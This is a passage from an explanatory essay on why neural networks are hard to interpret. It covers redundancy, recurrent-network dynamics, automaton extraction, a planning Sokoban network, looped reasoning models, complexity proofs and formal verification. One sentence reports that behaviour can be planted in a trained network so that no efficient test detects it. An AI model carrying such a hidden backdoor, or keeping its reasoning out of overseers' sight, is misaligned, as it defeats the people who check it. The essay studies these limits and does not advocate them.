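These symmetries alone are a small problem, because an analyst can choose a standard scale and ordering, much as people reduce fractions to their lowest terms. Networks trained from different random weights may differ in deeper ways, although *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that their internal representations are often similar. The degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

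Redundancy is a more serious problem because it can mislead experiments. Suppose neurons A and B both receive a signal x. A copies the signal, so A = ReLU(x), and B supplies whatever A leaves out, so B = ReLU(x − A). The output is A + B. When x is 1, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to zero, B rises to 1 and the output does not change. Ablating only B does not change the output either. The researcher might conclude that neither neuron matters, although A normally produces the entire output. Only ablating both shows that the network needs at least one of them.

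Language models do something similar. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from a language model, another layer partly made up for the loss. They named this the hydra effect in 2023. Barez and colleagues list it as one reason researchers who have correctly located a mechanism may still fail to control the behaviour it produces.

### Perhaps there is no short explanation

Even without these obstacles, there may be no reasonably short explanation to find. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who study learning in brains and machines, raised this possibility in 2019. They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that after training, its knowledge of many kinds of object is stored in millions of weights. They argued that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through the resulting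 connections, and suggested that the same may be true of brains.

Simon and colleagues illustrate this argument in a footnote with the task of writing a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using the brightness of each pixel. People turned to deep learning because they could not write one. If a good formula needs millions of numbers, a network that contains it will need them too, however well its neurons are labelled.

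The code that makes a network does not explain everything about it, though. The programs that trained Pomerleau's networks contained nothing about grass. That mistake came from the training images, and a person could have predicted it only by running the training or studying the images closely. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) described how hard it is to know what to do with complete information. Researchers can know every connection and the behaviour of every neuron in an artificial network, along with its learning rule and all its training examples, and they still have to decide what would count as understanding it.

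The main reply to Lillicrap and Kording is that training favours patterns that can be compressed. A network that only memorised its examples would do badly on new ones, so one that does well must have found some regularity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites grokking, in which a network memorises its training data, seems to make no further progress for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new examples right. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if a general method had replaced a long list of cases.

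A large network can still have a simple description. *On Simplicity and Complexity* includes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to track all 5,000 neurons.

The scope of this reply is uncertain. Simon and colleagues report that researchers widely believe deep networks are biased towards simple functions, but have described this bias precisely only in very specific settings. A function that is simple in the mathematical sense can also still be hard to read. Superposition, for example, is a form of compression that makes neurons harder to interpret, just as a zipped file is harder to read than the document inside it.

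Some knowledge is also hard to compress. No rule generates the birthdays of a thousand people, so a network that can recite them has to store about as much information as the list contains. A person could still understand how the network looks up a birthday without learning all thousand. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore strong against a short and complete account of a large model, but weaker against a short account of how the model carries out a particular task. It is weakest for tasks that follow a rule, such as arithmetic, and strongest for tasks that depend on a vast number of exceptions and loosely related facts.

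### Which obstacles depend on size

Of these obstacles, only the lack of a short description requires a large network, because ten weights are already a short description, even if nobody has worked out what they do. The others can occur with a handful of neurons and get worse as the network grows.

| Obstacle | A very small example | What happens as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with several meanings | Two neurons that store A − B and A + B | There are more neurons to untangle, and spare neurons do not prevent mixing |
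| Superposition | Two features that share one neuron | The room for nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width |
| Multiplying bends | Two layers of two neurons, with four pieces | The maximum number of pieces can double with each layer, though typical networks stay far below it |
| Equivalent weights | Two hidden neurons that can trade places | The number of equivalent orderings explodes, but analysts can choose a standard one |
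| Backup after ablation | Two neurons, either of which can do the job | There are more combinations of parts to test |
| No short description | None | There is more room for facts and exceptions that no rule covers |

In a tiny network, an analyst can often overcome these obstacles by checking every possibility. Four hidden neurons give only 15 combinations to ablate, so testing them all will reveal any backup. A hundred neurons give about 10^30 combinations, which is too many to test.

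## Does recurrence make a network harder to analyse?

Recurrence makes a network's behaviour harder to predict over long sequences, because a small error in an analyst's description can grow at every step. But it can also make the network's method easier to find, because the same weights act at every step and, in many trained networks, the hidden state settles into a few simple patterns that an analyst can map.

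### What the loop adds

The simplest recurrent network has one neuron, no ReLU, and a single weight w on the neuron's own previous value:

h_{t+1} = w h_t + x_t

Each step multiplies whatever the neuron already holds by w, so after k more steps an input of 1 contributes w^k.

| w | Contribution after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 13,781 |

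If a weight acts only once, changing it by a tenth changes one product by a tenth. A recurrent weight acts at every step, so the same change can determine whether a neuron forgets an input, stores it or lets it overwhelm later ones. An analyst therefore can't judge a recurrent weight by its effect on a single step.

The hidden state also mixes memory with computation. A high activation might store a fact that the network will use fifty steps later, or an intermediate result that the next step will overwrite. The network's response to an item depends on everything that came before it, and there are more than a million possible sequences of just 20 zeros and ones.

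The tent map, whose two neurons double any number between 0 and 1/2, can also run in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. Suppose one copy starts at 0 and another at 2^−30, which is less than a billionth. The first copy stays at 0. The second doubles at every step, reaching 1/2 after 29 steps and 1 after 30, so the gap between them grows to the map's whole range.

Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions. Each step loses one binary digit of precision, so predicting the tent map 100 steps ahead requires about 100 binary digits of the starting value. Computers commonly store numbers to 53 binary digits. If the starting value has exactly 53 binary digits after the point, the computed sequence reaches 0 at step 54 and stays there, although almost all starting values give sequences that never settle when computed exactly. A person can understand this network completely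 from its formula and still be unable to predict its state after 100 steps.

Many recurrent networks are much more stable. With w = 0.9, differences shrink. A large network can shrink differences in some directions and preserve or magnify them in others, so a natural way to analyse one is to identify the directions in which each happens.

### Fixed points

A fixed point is a hidden state that stays the same between steps unless an input moves it. Take a single neuron with the rule h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t), where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A state of 0 stays at 0. A state of 0.1 moves to 0.20, then to 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and levels off near 0.96. A state of −0.1 moves to about −0.96 in the same way. The neuron can therefore store one bit, which a strong enough input can flip.

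Close to a fixed point, the network is almost linear. Near 0, each update roughly doubles the state's distance from 0, so that point is unstable. Near 0.96, each update cuts the distance from that point to about a sixth, so it is stable. The three fixed points and their rates are enough to explain what the neuron does from any starting state.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a method for large networks. Their program measures how fast the hidden state is changing and adjusts the state until the speed is zero or close to it. It starts from many states that the network visits in normal use, then computes a linear approximation around each point it finds. Running the network alone would lead only to stable points.

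They tested the method on a network of 1,000 neurons that remembered three bits. Brief pulses on three inputs set the bits, and three outputs had to show the latest settings. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles, which attract the state along 999 directions and repel it along one. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle, then switched to a new memory. The other two points each had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

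Eight memories and the saddles between them explain how this network stores and changes its bits, even though a thousand neurons can have a million connections between them. The method also worked on a network of 100 neurons that averaged the last two pulses it had received. That network kept the two values on a nearly flat sheet of slow points, where the state drifted too slowly to matter for the task. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on problems with more dimensions.

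### A line that counts words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, tried the method on a more realistic task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. In their main example, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

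They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a line in that network. A word like "delicious" pushed the state towards the positive end and "mediocre" pushed it towards the negative end, while neutral words barely moved it. Between positive and negative words the state stayed where it was, much like the neuron with w = 1. Movement along the line took about 1,000 words to fade, much longer than the average Yelp review in the data, which had about 175 words. The network was mostly counting positive and negative words. Nearly all the other networks did the same, although one of the simplest type learned a different solution.

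The explanation is short partly because the task is easy. A model that ignored word order scored 93.4% on the Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the network in the main example, and it beat all four types of recurrent network on IMDB film reviews. The line doesn't explain how a network handles a phrase like "not bad", where word order matters.

The linear approximation also cannot replace the network. It was wrong by about 10% on a single step, and the errors built up over a review until it classified much less accurately than the original. An analyst can therefore identify the general mechanism correctly and still make poor predictions.

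*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used an artificial task in which "extremely" affected the next word and "not" affected the next four. Besides the line, the trained network had short-lived directions that tracked these two words. With more categories, the line becomes a shape with more dimensions. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into N categories uses a shape with N − 1 dimensions. This is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four, but the 49-dimensional shape for 50 categories can't be drawn.

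### Cells that track quotation marks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) looked at individual parts of the hidden state instead. They trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. An LSTM has memory cells controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. One gate sets how much of a cell's old value to keep, and another sets how much new information to add.

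One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character, so it measured the length of the line. Some cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and the values of others rose as the code became more deeply indented. Training sent corrections back through only 100 characters, but one cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long, which suggests it had learned a general rule for quotations and not just examples of a certain length.

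These were the cells whose activity people could recognise. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that most units in recurrent networks have no clear interpretation, and they cite evidence that interpretable units are no more important to a network's performance than the others. A cell that switches on inside quotation marks also might not be what the network uses to close them, which could be tested by ablating the cell.

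### Replacing a network with a flowchart

For tasks with strict rules, an analyst may be able to replace the whole network with a finite automaton, a kind of flowchart with a fixed set of states in which each input symbol determines the next state. The automaton accepts or rejects the input depending on the state it ends in. Four states are enough to check whether a string has an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, because the automaton only has to track whether each count so far is odd or even.

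Any recurrent network that reads a fixed set of symbols on a real computer has such a flowchart, because the computer can store only finitely many hidden states. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) reports that recurrent networks with limited precision behave more like finite automata, whereas those with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can answer every question about them. But 50 neurons stored at 32 bits each have 2^1600 possible states, so the flowchart is useful only if a small one matches the network.

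In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proposed dividing each neuron's range into equal intervals and treating every box this creates as a state of an automaton. With two intervals per neuron, 8 neurons give 256 boxes and 50 neurons give about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran this method for 1,000 seconds on each of their networks. It did not finish on any of them, and the partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states.

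Their own method starts with a very small automaton and adds detail only when a specific string shows that it needs more. It uses an algorithm called L*, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which the program answers by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network. To answer this, the program compares the proposed automaton with a coarse division of the hidden states and runs the network on any string where the two disagree.

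The extraction method recovered the correct automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. It also recovered the exact target language for 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages. These languages had only a few letters and needed few states. A completed extraction doesn't prove that the automaton and the network agree on every string.

The method of Weiss and colleagues gave its most useful result on a network it failed to summarise, an LSTM they had trained to recognise simple email addresses. The LSTM was right on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing for 400 seconds found no such mistake. The last automaton the method proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance, probably because the network had learned something too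 irregular for any small automaton to match.

### A network that plans ahead

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by trial and error. The network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move.

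The researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict the network's future moves from its hidden state. The probes predicted which way boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the hidden state could also redirect a box, which is evidence that the network used this information. In the most favourable version of the test, the edit worked 82.5% of the time.

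The network's plan also improved as it ran longer. Giving it six extra rounds of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra rounds, it sometimes walked in circles that would have looked pointless to someone watching only its moves, but its plan changed 60% faster during those circles than at other times.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then explained much of how the network builds its plan. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will later move right, and other channels do the same for other directions. They found that 59 channels hold planned paths. Erasing these channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37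 reduced it by 10.5%.

The weights extend each path a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If there are two possible paths for the same box, the one with the higher activations suppresses the other.

Repetition helped the researchers analyse this network. It applies the same small sets of weights to every square in every round, so working out what one set does explains how it extends paths anywhere on the board. The researchers checked this by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

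The account is still partial, since 21 channels have no label, but it changed an earlier conclusion. In 2024 the researchers thought, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans before choosing one. The 2025 study found two competing paths active at once and the weights that select between them. This comes close to the earlier study's definition of search. Researchers had to analyse the weights to learn how the network chose the plan that probes had detected.

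### Models that loop before they answer

Since 2025, researchers have built recurrence into some reasoning models. A looped or recurrent-depth model passes its hidden state through the same layers several times before it produces an answer. Some developers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate steps stay in the hidden state and never appear as readable text.

One well-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. It has only 27 million parameters, and its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles about coloured grids. They attributed this score to its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module guides a faster one.

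ARC Prize, which tests entries on the benchmark and is separate from the Alignment Research Center, looked for the source of this performance. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles and a series of ablations on public ones. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. An outer loop, which feeds the model's draft answer back in for refinement, mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it.

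The loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Most of the performance came from training on the worked examples for the test puzzles themselves. When ARC Prize trained the model on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. The part of the design that had seemed to explain the model's performance mattered little. These ablations show which parts matter, but not what the loop computes.

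*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined the model's hidden states and found several fixed points for a puzzle, some of which correspond to wrong answers. The model usually settles at the first one it reaches, which tends to be the one closest to its starting state. This explains some of its mistakes, and the researchers used these findings to improve its performance.

Fixed points also appear in larger looped models. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four language models, including one with 1.4 billion parameters. In three of them, each layer in the loop quickly approached its own fixed point, so the hidden state kept repeating the same cycle. The attention patterns also repeated. Each pass often went through stages similar to those of an ordinary transformer from its first layer to its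 last. An analyst who understands one later pass through such a model has therefore learned a lot about the rest.

The fourth model, Ouro, never settled. When the researchers ran it for more passes than it was trained with, its layers gradually changed what they did, and its performance had fallen in earlier tests with extra passes. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which one number multiplies the state carried from each pass to the next, like w in the one-neuron network. They used at most 16 passes in training and then ran the models for up to 128. With a multiplier of 0.25, the stages stayed the same, but with a multiplier of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

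Designers can therefore make looped models easier to analyse by making them settle, although this might limit what the models can do. The sentiment networks needed a direction with a multiplier close to 1 to remember a whole review. Three of the four looped models reduce the risk of forgetting by feeding the original input back in at every pass, but Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. A fixed point shows only that a calculation has finished. Blayney and colleagues measure how widely attention spreads over the text and how early the answer becomes readable, but these measurements do not identify the individual steps of an argument.

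### Answers thousands of tokens long

An ordinary transformer also runs in a loop when it generates text, because each new token becomes part of the next input. This loop helps analysts in one way, because some of the intermediate results are words they can read. But the model can draw on all of the text so far, and that text keeps growing, so there is no hidden state of constant size to search for fixed points, as there was in the sentiment networks.

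The program that picks each of a language model's tokens usually does so partly at random, and a single different word early on can change the rest of the answer. To explain the answer a model gave, an analyst has to account for these random choices as well as the weights.

Many detailed explanations of language models cover only a short piece of behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave in 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an analysis of the weights can apply to every input. In a 10,000-token answer, the model computes each token from a different text, so explaining the answer token by token would take 10,000 prompt-specific analyses.

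Errors would also add up. If an account of a model predicted each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would predict a whole 1,000-token answer correctly 37% of the time and a whole 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. But a model can sometimes recover from an early slip, and people rarely need to predict every word. They are more likely to want to know why the model reached a certain conclusion or took a certain action. That may depend on only a few of the 10,000 steps, but the analyst has to find them first.

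## What has been proved about the difficulty of analysis?

Finding the few neurons or steps that explain a network's behaviour is a search problem, and computer scientists can sometimes prove how much work a search requires. They have shown that several natural questions about networks almost certainly cannot be answered by any efficient general method, and that some questions about idealised recurrent networks cannot be answered by any general method at all. These theorems concern methods that must work on every possible network, so other methods could still succeed on many of the networks people train.

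### Four kinds of difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². For a network of 100 neurons, n² is 10,000 steps. An algorithm that tries every possible set of those neurons needs 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, and each extra neuron doubles that number.

Many problems, like sudoku, have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe none exists, but this is unproved.

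A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively only with some quantity that may be small in practice. Suppose an algorithm needs 2^k × n steps, where n is the number of neurons in a network and k is the number that an analyst thinks may contribute to some behavior. If n is a million and k is ten, the algorithm needs about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

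A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops.

All these terms describe a whole class of cases. If a problem is NP-hard, every known algorithm is slow on some cases, but we can't tell from this alone which cases those are or how common they are.

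### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model, all restricted to yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One is a single neuron that outputs yes when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. The other is a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin.

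Their example is a system that rejects a paper submitted to a journal. The author might want to know the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. The author might also want the shortest list of facts that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper contains. For example, the list could be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point.

| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network |
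|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of the inputs guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Above NP |
| How many ways of filling in missing inputs give a yes? | Polynomial time | Intractable | Intractable |

Every question is harder for ReLU networks than for decision diagrams. "Above NP" means that even a proposed answer is hard to check. Confirming that a short list of facts guarantees rejection requires showing that no combination of the other inputs changes the decision, which is itself a hard search.

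Counting is as hard for one neuron as for a whole network, so the simpler models are not easy to analyze in every respect. Barceló and colleagues also proved that some questions are harder to answer about deep networks than about shallow ones. They do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A decision tree can be easy to analyze by this measure and still be far too large to read.

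### Checking every input at once

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a network has some property on every input in a region. A typical property is that no tiny change to a photograph changes the label the network gives it. For ReLU networks, deciding whether the region contains an input that breaks the property is NP-complete.

A small construction based on the NP-complete problem 3-SAT shows why. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. If every clause has a neuron like this, the sum of their outputs is the number of failed clauses, which can reach zero only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

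Fractional inputs could give false solutions, so the construction adds two neurons for each variable to rule them out. These compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction needs only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of such networks, which the organisers use to catch bugs in verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

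### Searching for a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in plain feedforward networks, which transformers also contain. One of their results is that it is NP-complete to decide whether, for a given input x, a circuit of at most u neurons can produce the network's output on x by itself. Testing a proposed circuit takes a single run with the other neurons set to zero. Finding one is harder, because a network of 100 neurons has about 19 trillion sets of ten or fewer.

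A circuit that matches the network on one input may fail on the next. The global version of the problem requires a circuit that matches the network on every input. Such a circuit is hard to check as well as to find, and the problem is in the same class above NP as finding the shortest guarantee of a decision. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between the two versions partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a dataset and still mislead researchers.

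The problem stays hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and the circuit itself must be small. The hard cases are shallow networks with wide layers, because a shallow network with narrow layers has so few neurons that a computer can try every combination. This is compatible with the finding of Barceló and colleagues, since a problem can be hard for shallow networks and harder still for deep ones.

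Adolfi and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. They also ruled out polynomial-time methods that let the analyst choose any percentage margin above the smallest size, with smaller margins taking more computing time. The same goes for polynomial-time algorithms that fail on only a small number of cases, and for those that use random choices and are right with high probability. These results don't by themselves rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary.

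Analysts can efficiently find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on x and contains at least one neuron known to be essential because removing it breaks the circuit. A program puts the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so there must be a point where removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. To find such a point, the program tests the halfway point, keeps the half that starts with a working circuit and ends with a broken one, and repeats. For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests, but the resulting circuit may include hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

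Some other questions are also manageable. A program can find, in polynomial time, neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, because it only has to run the network on the examples and check each neuron's activation. Checking for backup neurons is fixed-parameter tractable. With 20 suspected neurons, a program can ablate each of the roughly one million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

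### Recurrent networks and the halting problem

Some questions about recurrent networks are undecidable because these networks can read strings of any length. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether two ReLU recurrent networks give the same probability to every string. An analyst who wants to replace a network with a simpler one would need to answer this question.

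The proof relies on earlier work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who showed that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape. One network with 886 hidden neurons is enough for all of them. It stores the tape in the digits of its activations, so a few neurons can hold a tape of any length if their activations can have unlimited digits. Chen and colleagues then reason as follows:

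1. Take any program and build a recurrent network that carries out one step of it for each symbol in the string. A signal inside the network stays at 0 unless the program stops, when it becomes 1 for a single step.
2. Make the network predict whether the string will continue or end. While the signal is 0, each option gets a probability of one half. When the signal is 1, the probability of ending rises to about 73%.
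3. Build another network that always gives each option one half.
4. The two networks agree on every string only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether two networks agree would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A finite automaton with only one state can replace the comparison network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) uses this to prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a finite automaton matches a recurrent network. Methods that extract automata, like the one by Weiss and colleagues, therefore cannot always end with a guarantee of a perfect match.

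Undecidability does not put any particular network beyond analysis. The theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all networks.

It also depends on unlimited precision, an assumption that Cotterell and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic. The usual encoding uses two binary digits for each tape symbol, so an ordinary number with 53 binary digits could hold only 26 symbols. According to *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), simple recurrent networks with bounded precision and one step per symbol are equivalent to finite automata. A program can then decide whether two of these networks agree by working through every pair of hidden states, but even a small network has too many hidden states for this to be practical.

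Limiting the length of the strings also makes the question decidable, since a program can try them all. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that the time this takes can still grow exponentially with the number of digits in the limit. A limit of one million takes seven digits to write, but the check may require running the network for a million steps. This proof again assumes unlimited precision.

For networks with limited precision, Marzouk and de la Higuera proved a weaker result, that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than a given amount on strings up to a given length. But the network in their proof has two neurons and no memory, while the automaton encodes the whole 3-SAT problem. The result is evidence that automata can be hard to compare with other things, and it reveals little about networks. A theorem by Chen and colleagues is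 more relevant because the difficulty lies in the network. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network gives any string of limited length a probability above some threshold, even when the network's string probabilities sum to 1.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst cases?

Nobody trains a network to encode a 3-SAT problem or a Turing machine. Trained networks might have enough structure to be easy to analyse, in which case the theorems would matter little in practice.

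Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume that they have helpful structure. They add that current methods for finding circuits often give inconsistent or unfaithful results, as one would expect if the problem were hard in practice. These failures are weak evidence, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

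Some evidence also supports the objection. SAT is NP-complete, but SAT solvers work reasonably well in practice, so Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into SAT. For random networks, some estimates of average behaviour already outperform sampling.

Known structure can make a model much easier to analyze. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) audited a digit classifier with 16 inputs that can each take four values, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. Eleven of the inputs were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test cases, but 15 were necessary over all combinations. Because the classifier was a decision tree, a program could compare its branches directly instead of running billions of cases. Simas also proved that when a model is an arbitrary logic circuit, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is as hard as an NP-complete problem.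 A neural network's weights do not come with a list of branches, so an analyst would first have to discover some other structure that serves the same purpose.

People can also create worst cases deliberately. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

So no single efficient method is likely to find the smallest circuit in every network, or to prove any given property of it. Researchers have to measure how often a good method fails on trained networks.

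### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers have measured the difficulty of analysis most carefully in verification. Leading tools compute the range of values that each neuron can take over a region of inputs. If the range of outputs excludes the forbidden ones, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the tool can pick a neuron that is on in part of the region and off in the rest, and handle the two cases separately. Splitting on twenty such neurons can produce about a million cases.

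Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the largest being an image classifier. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as that classifier. The tools mostly check narrow properties, such as whether a network's label for one image stays the same under small changes to the image. In one benchmark, the change is a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark covers every state of a control system within set bounds, but its networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The networks in the sentence-classification task also have about 4,000 parameters. Their inputs are numerical summaries from a larger language model, and the tools verify nothing about that model.

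The best evidence on how often verifiers fail comes from six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 2,994 (5%), so most cases were far from the worst case. But it failed on 14% of checks for the hardest of the six networks. That network labelled 85% of images correctly, and the tool could prove that the label was correct and robust for only 60%.

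Difficulty also depends on how a network's weights are arranged, so two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons switch on and off within the region, which makes the same property harder to prove.

A proof that a label is stable does not explain how the network chose it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used α,β-CROWN to check explanations of that choice. They combined a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network that gave both the same input. The verifier tried to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set distance of each other for every input in a small region. Their program started with the full network and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof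 succeeded. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with tests on sample inputs instead of proofs.

| Image task | Average circuit size with tests | Average circuit size with proofs | Tested circuits that held across the region | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
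| GTSRB | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with proofs held across the region, and they were larger by only a few components. The tests took less than a second on average, while a guarantee took minutes of computing on these small vision networks. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and the method is limited by the verifiers it depends on.

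Removing one component at a time can also stop before reaching the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit has three parts that compute A, B and B, and its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of B cancel out, so A alone would be enough. But removing either copy alone changes the output, so this method keeps all three parts. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions on the proofs that prevent this, and offer a slower search that can approach the smallest circuit.

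### Is running a network the only way to predict it?

Stephen Wolfram has argued that for some systems, even people who know the rules exactly cannot predict a later step without working through the earlier ones. He calls this computational irreducibility. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) sums up the idea as "there is no formula that directly gives step n". If trained networks were like this, an analyst could not predict their behaviour without doing as much work as running them.

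Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules have shortcuts. Rule 158's pattern is so regular that a person could write down row 1,000 without working out the earlier rows. Rule 30's pattern has no obvious order and no apparent shortcut. Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no shortcut.

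Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, defined computational irreducibility precisely. Roughly, a system is irreducible if every program that can compute its state at any given step must, along the way, produce data from which the earlier states can be computed quickly. They proved that no program can predict such a system more than a constant factor faster than an efficient simulation can. They left open whether Rule 30, or any other specific system they considered, meets the definition.

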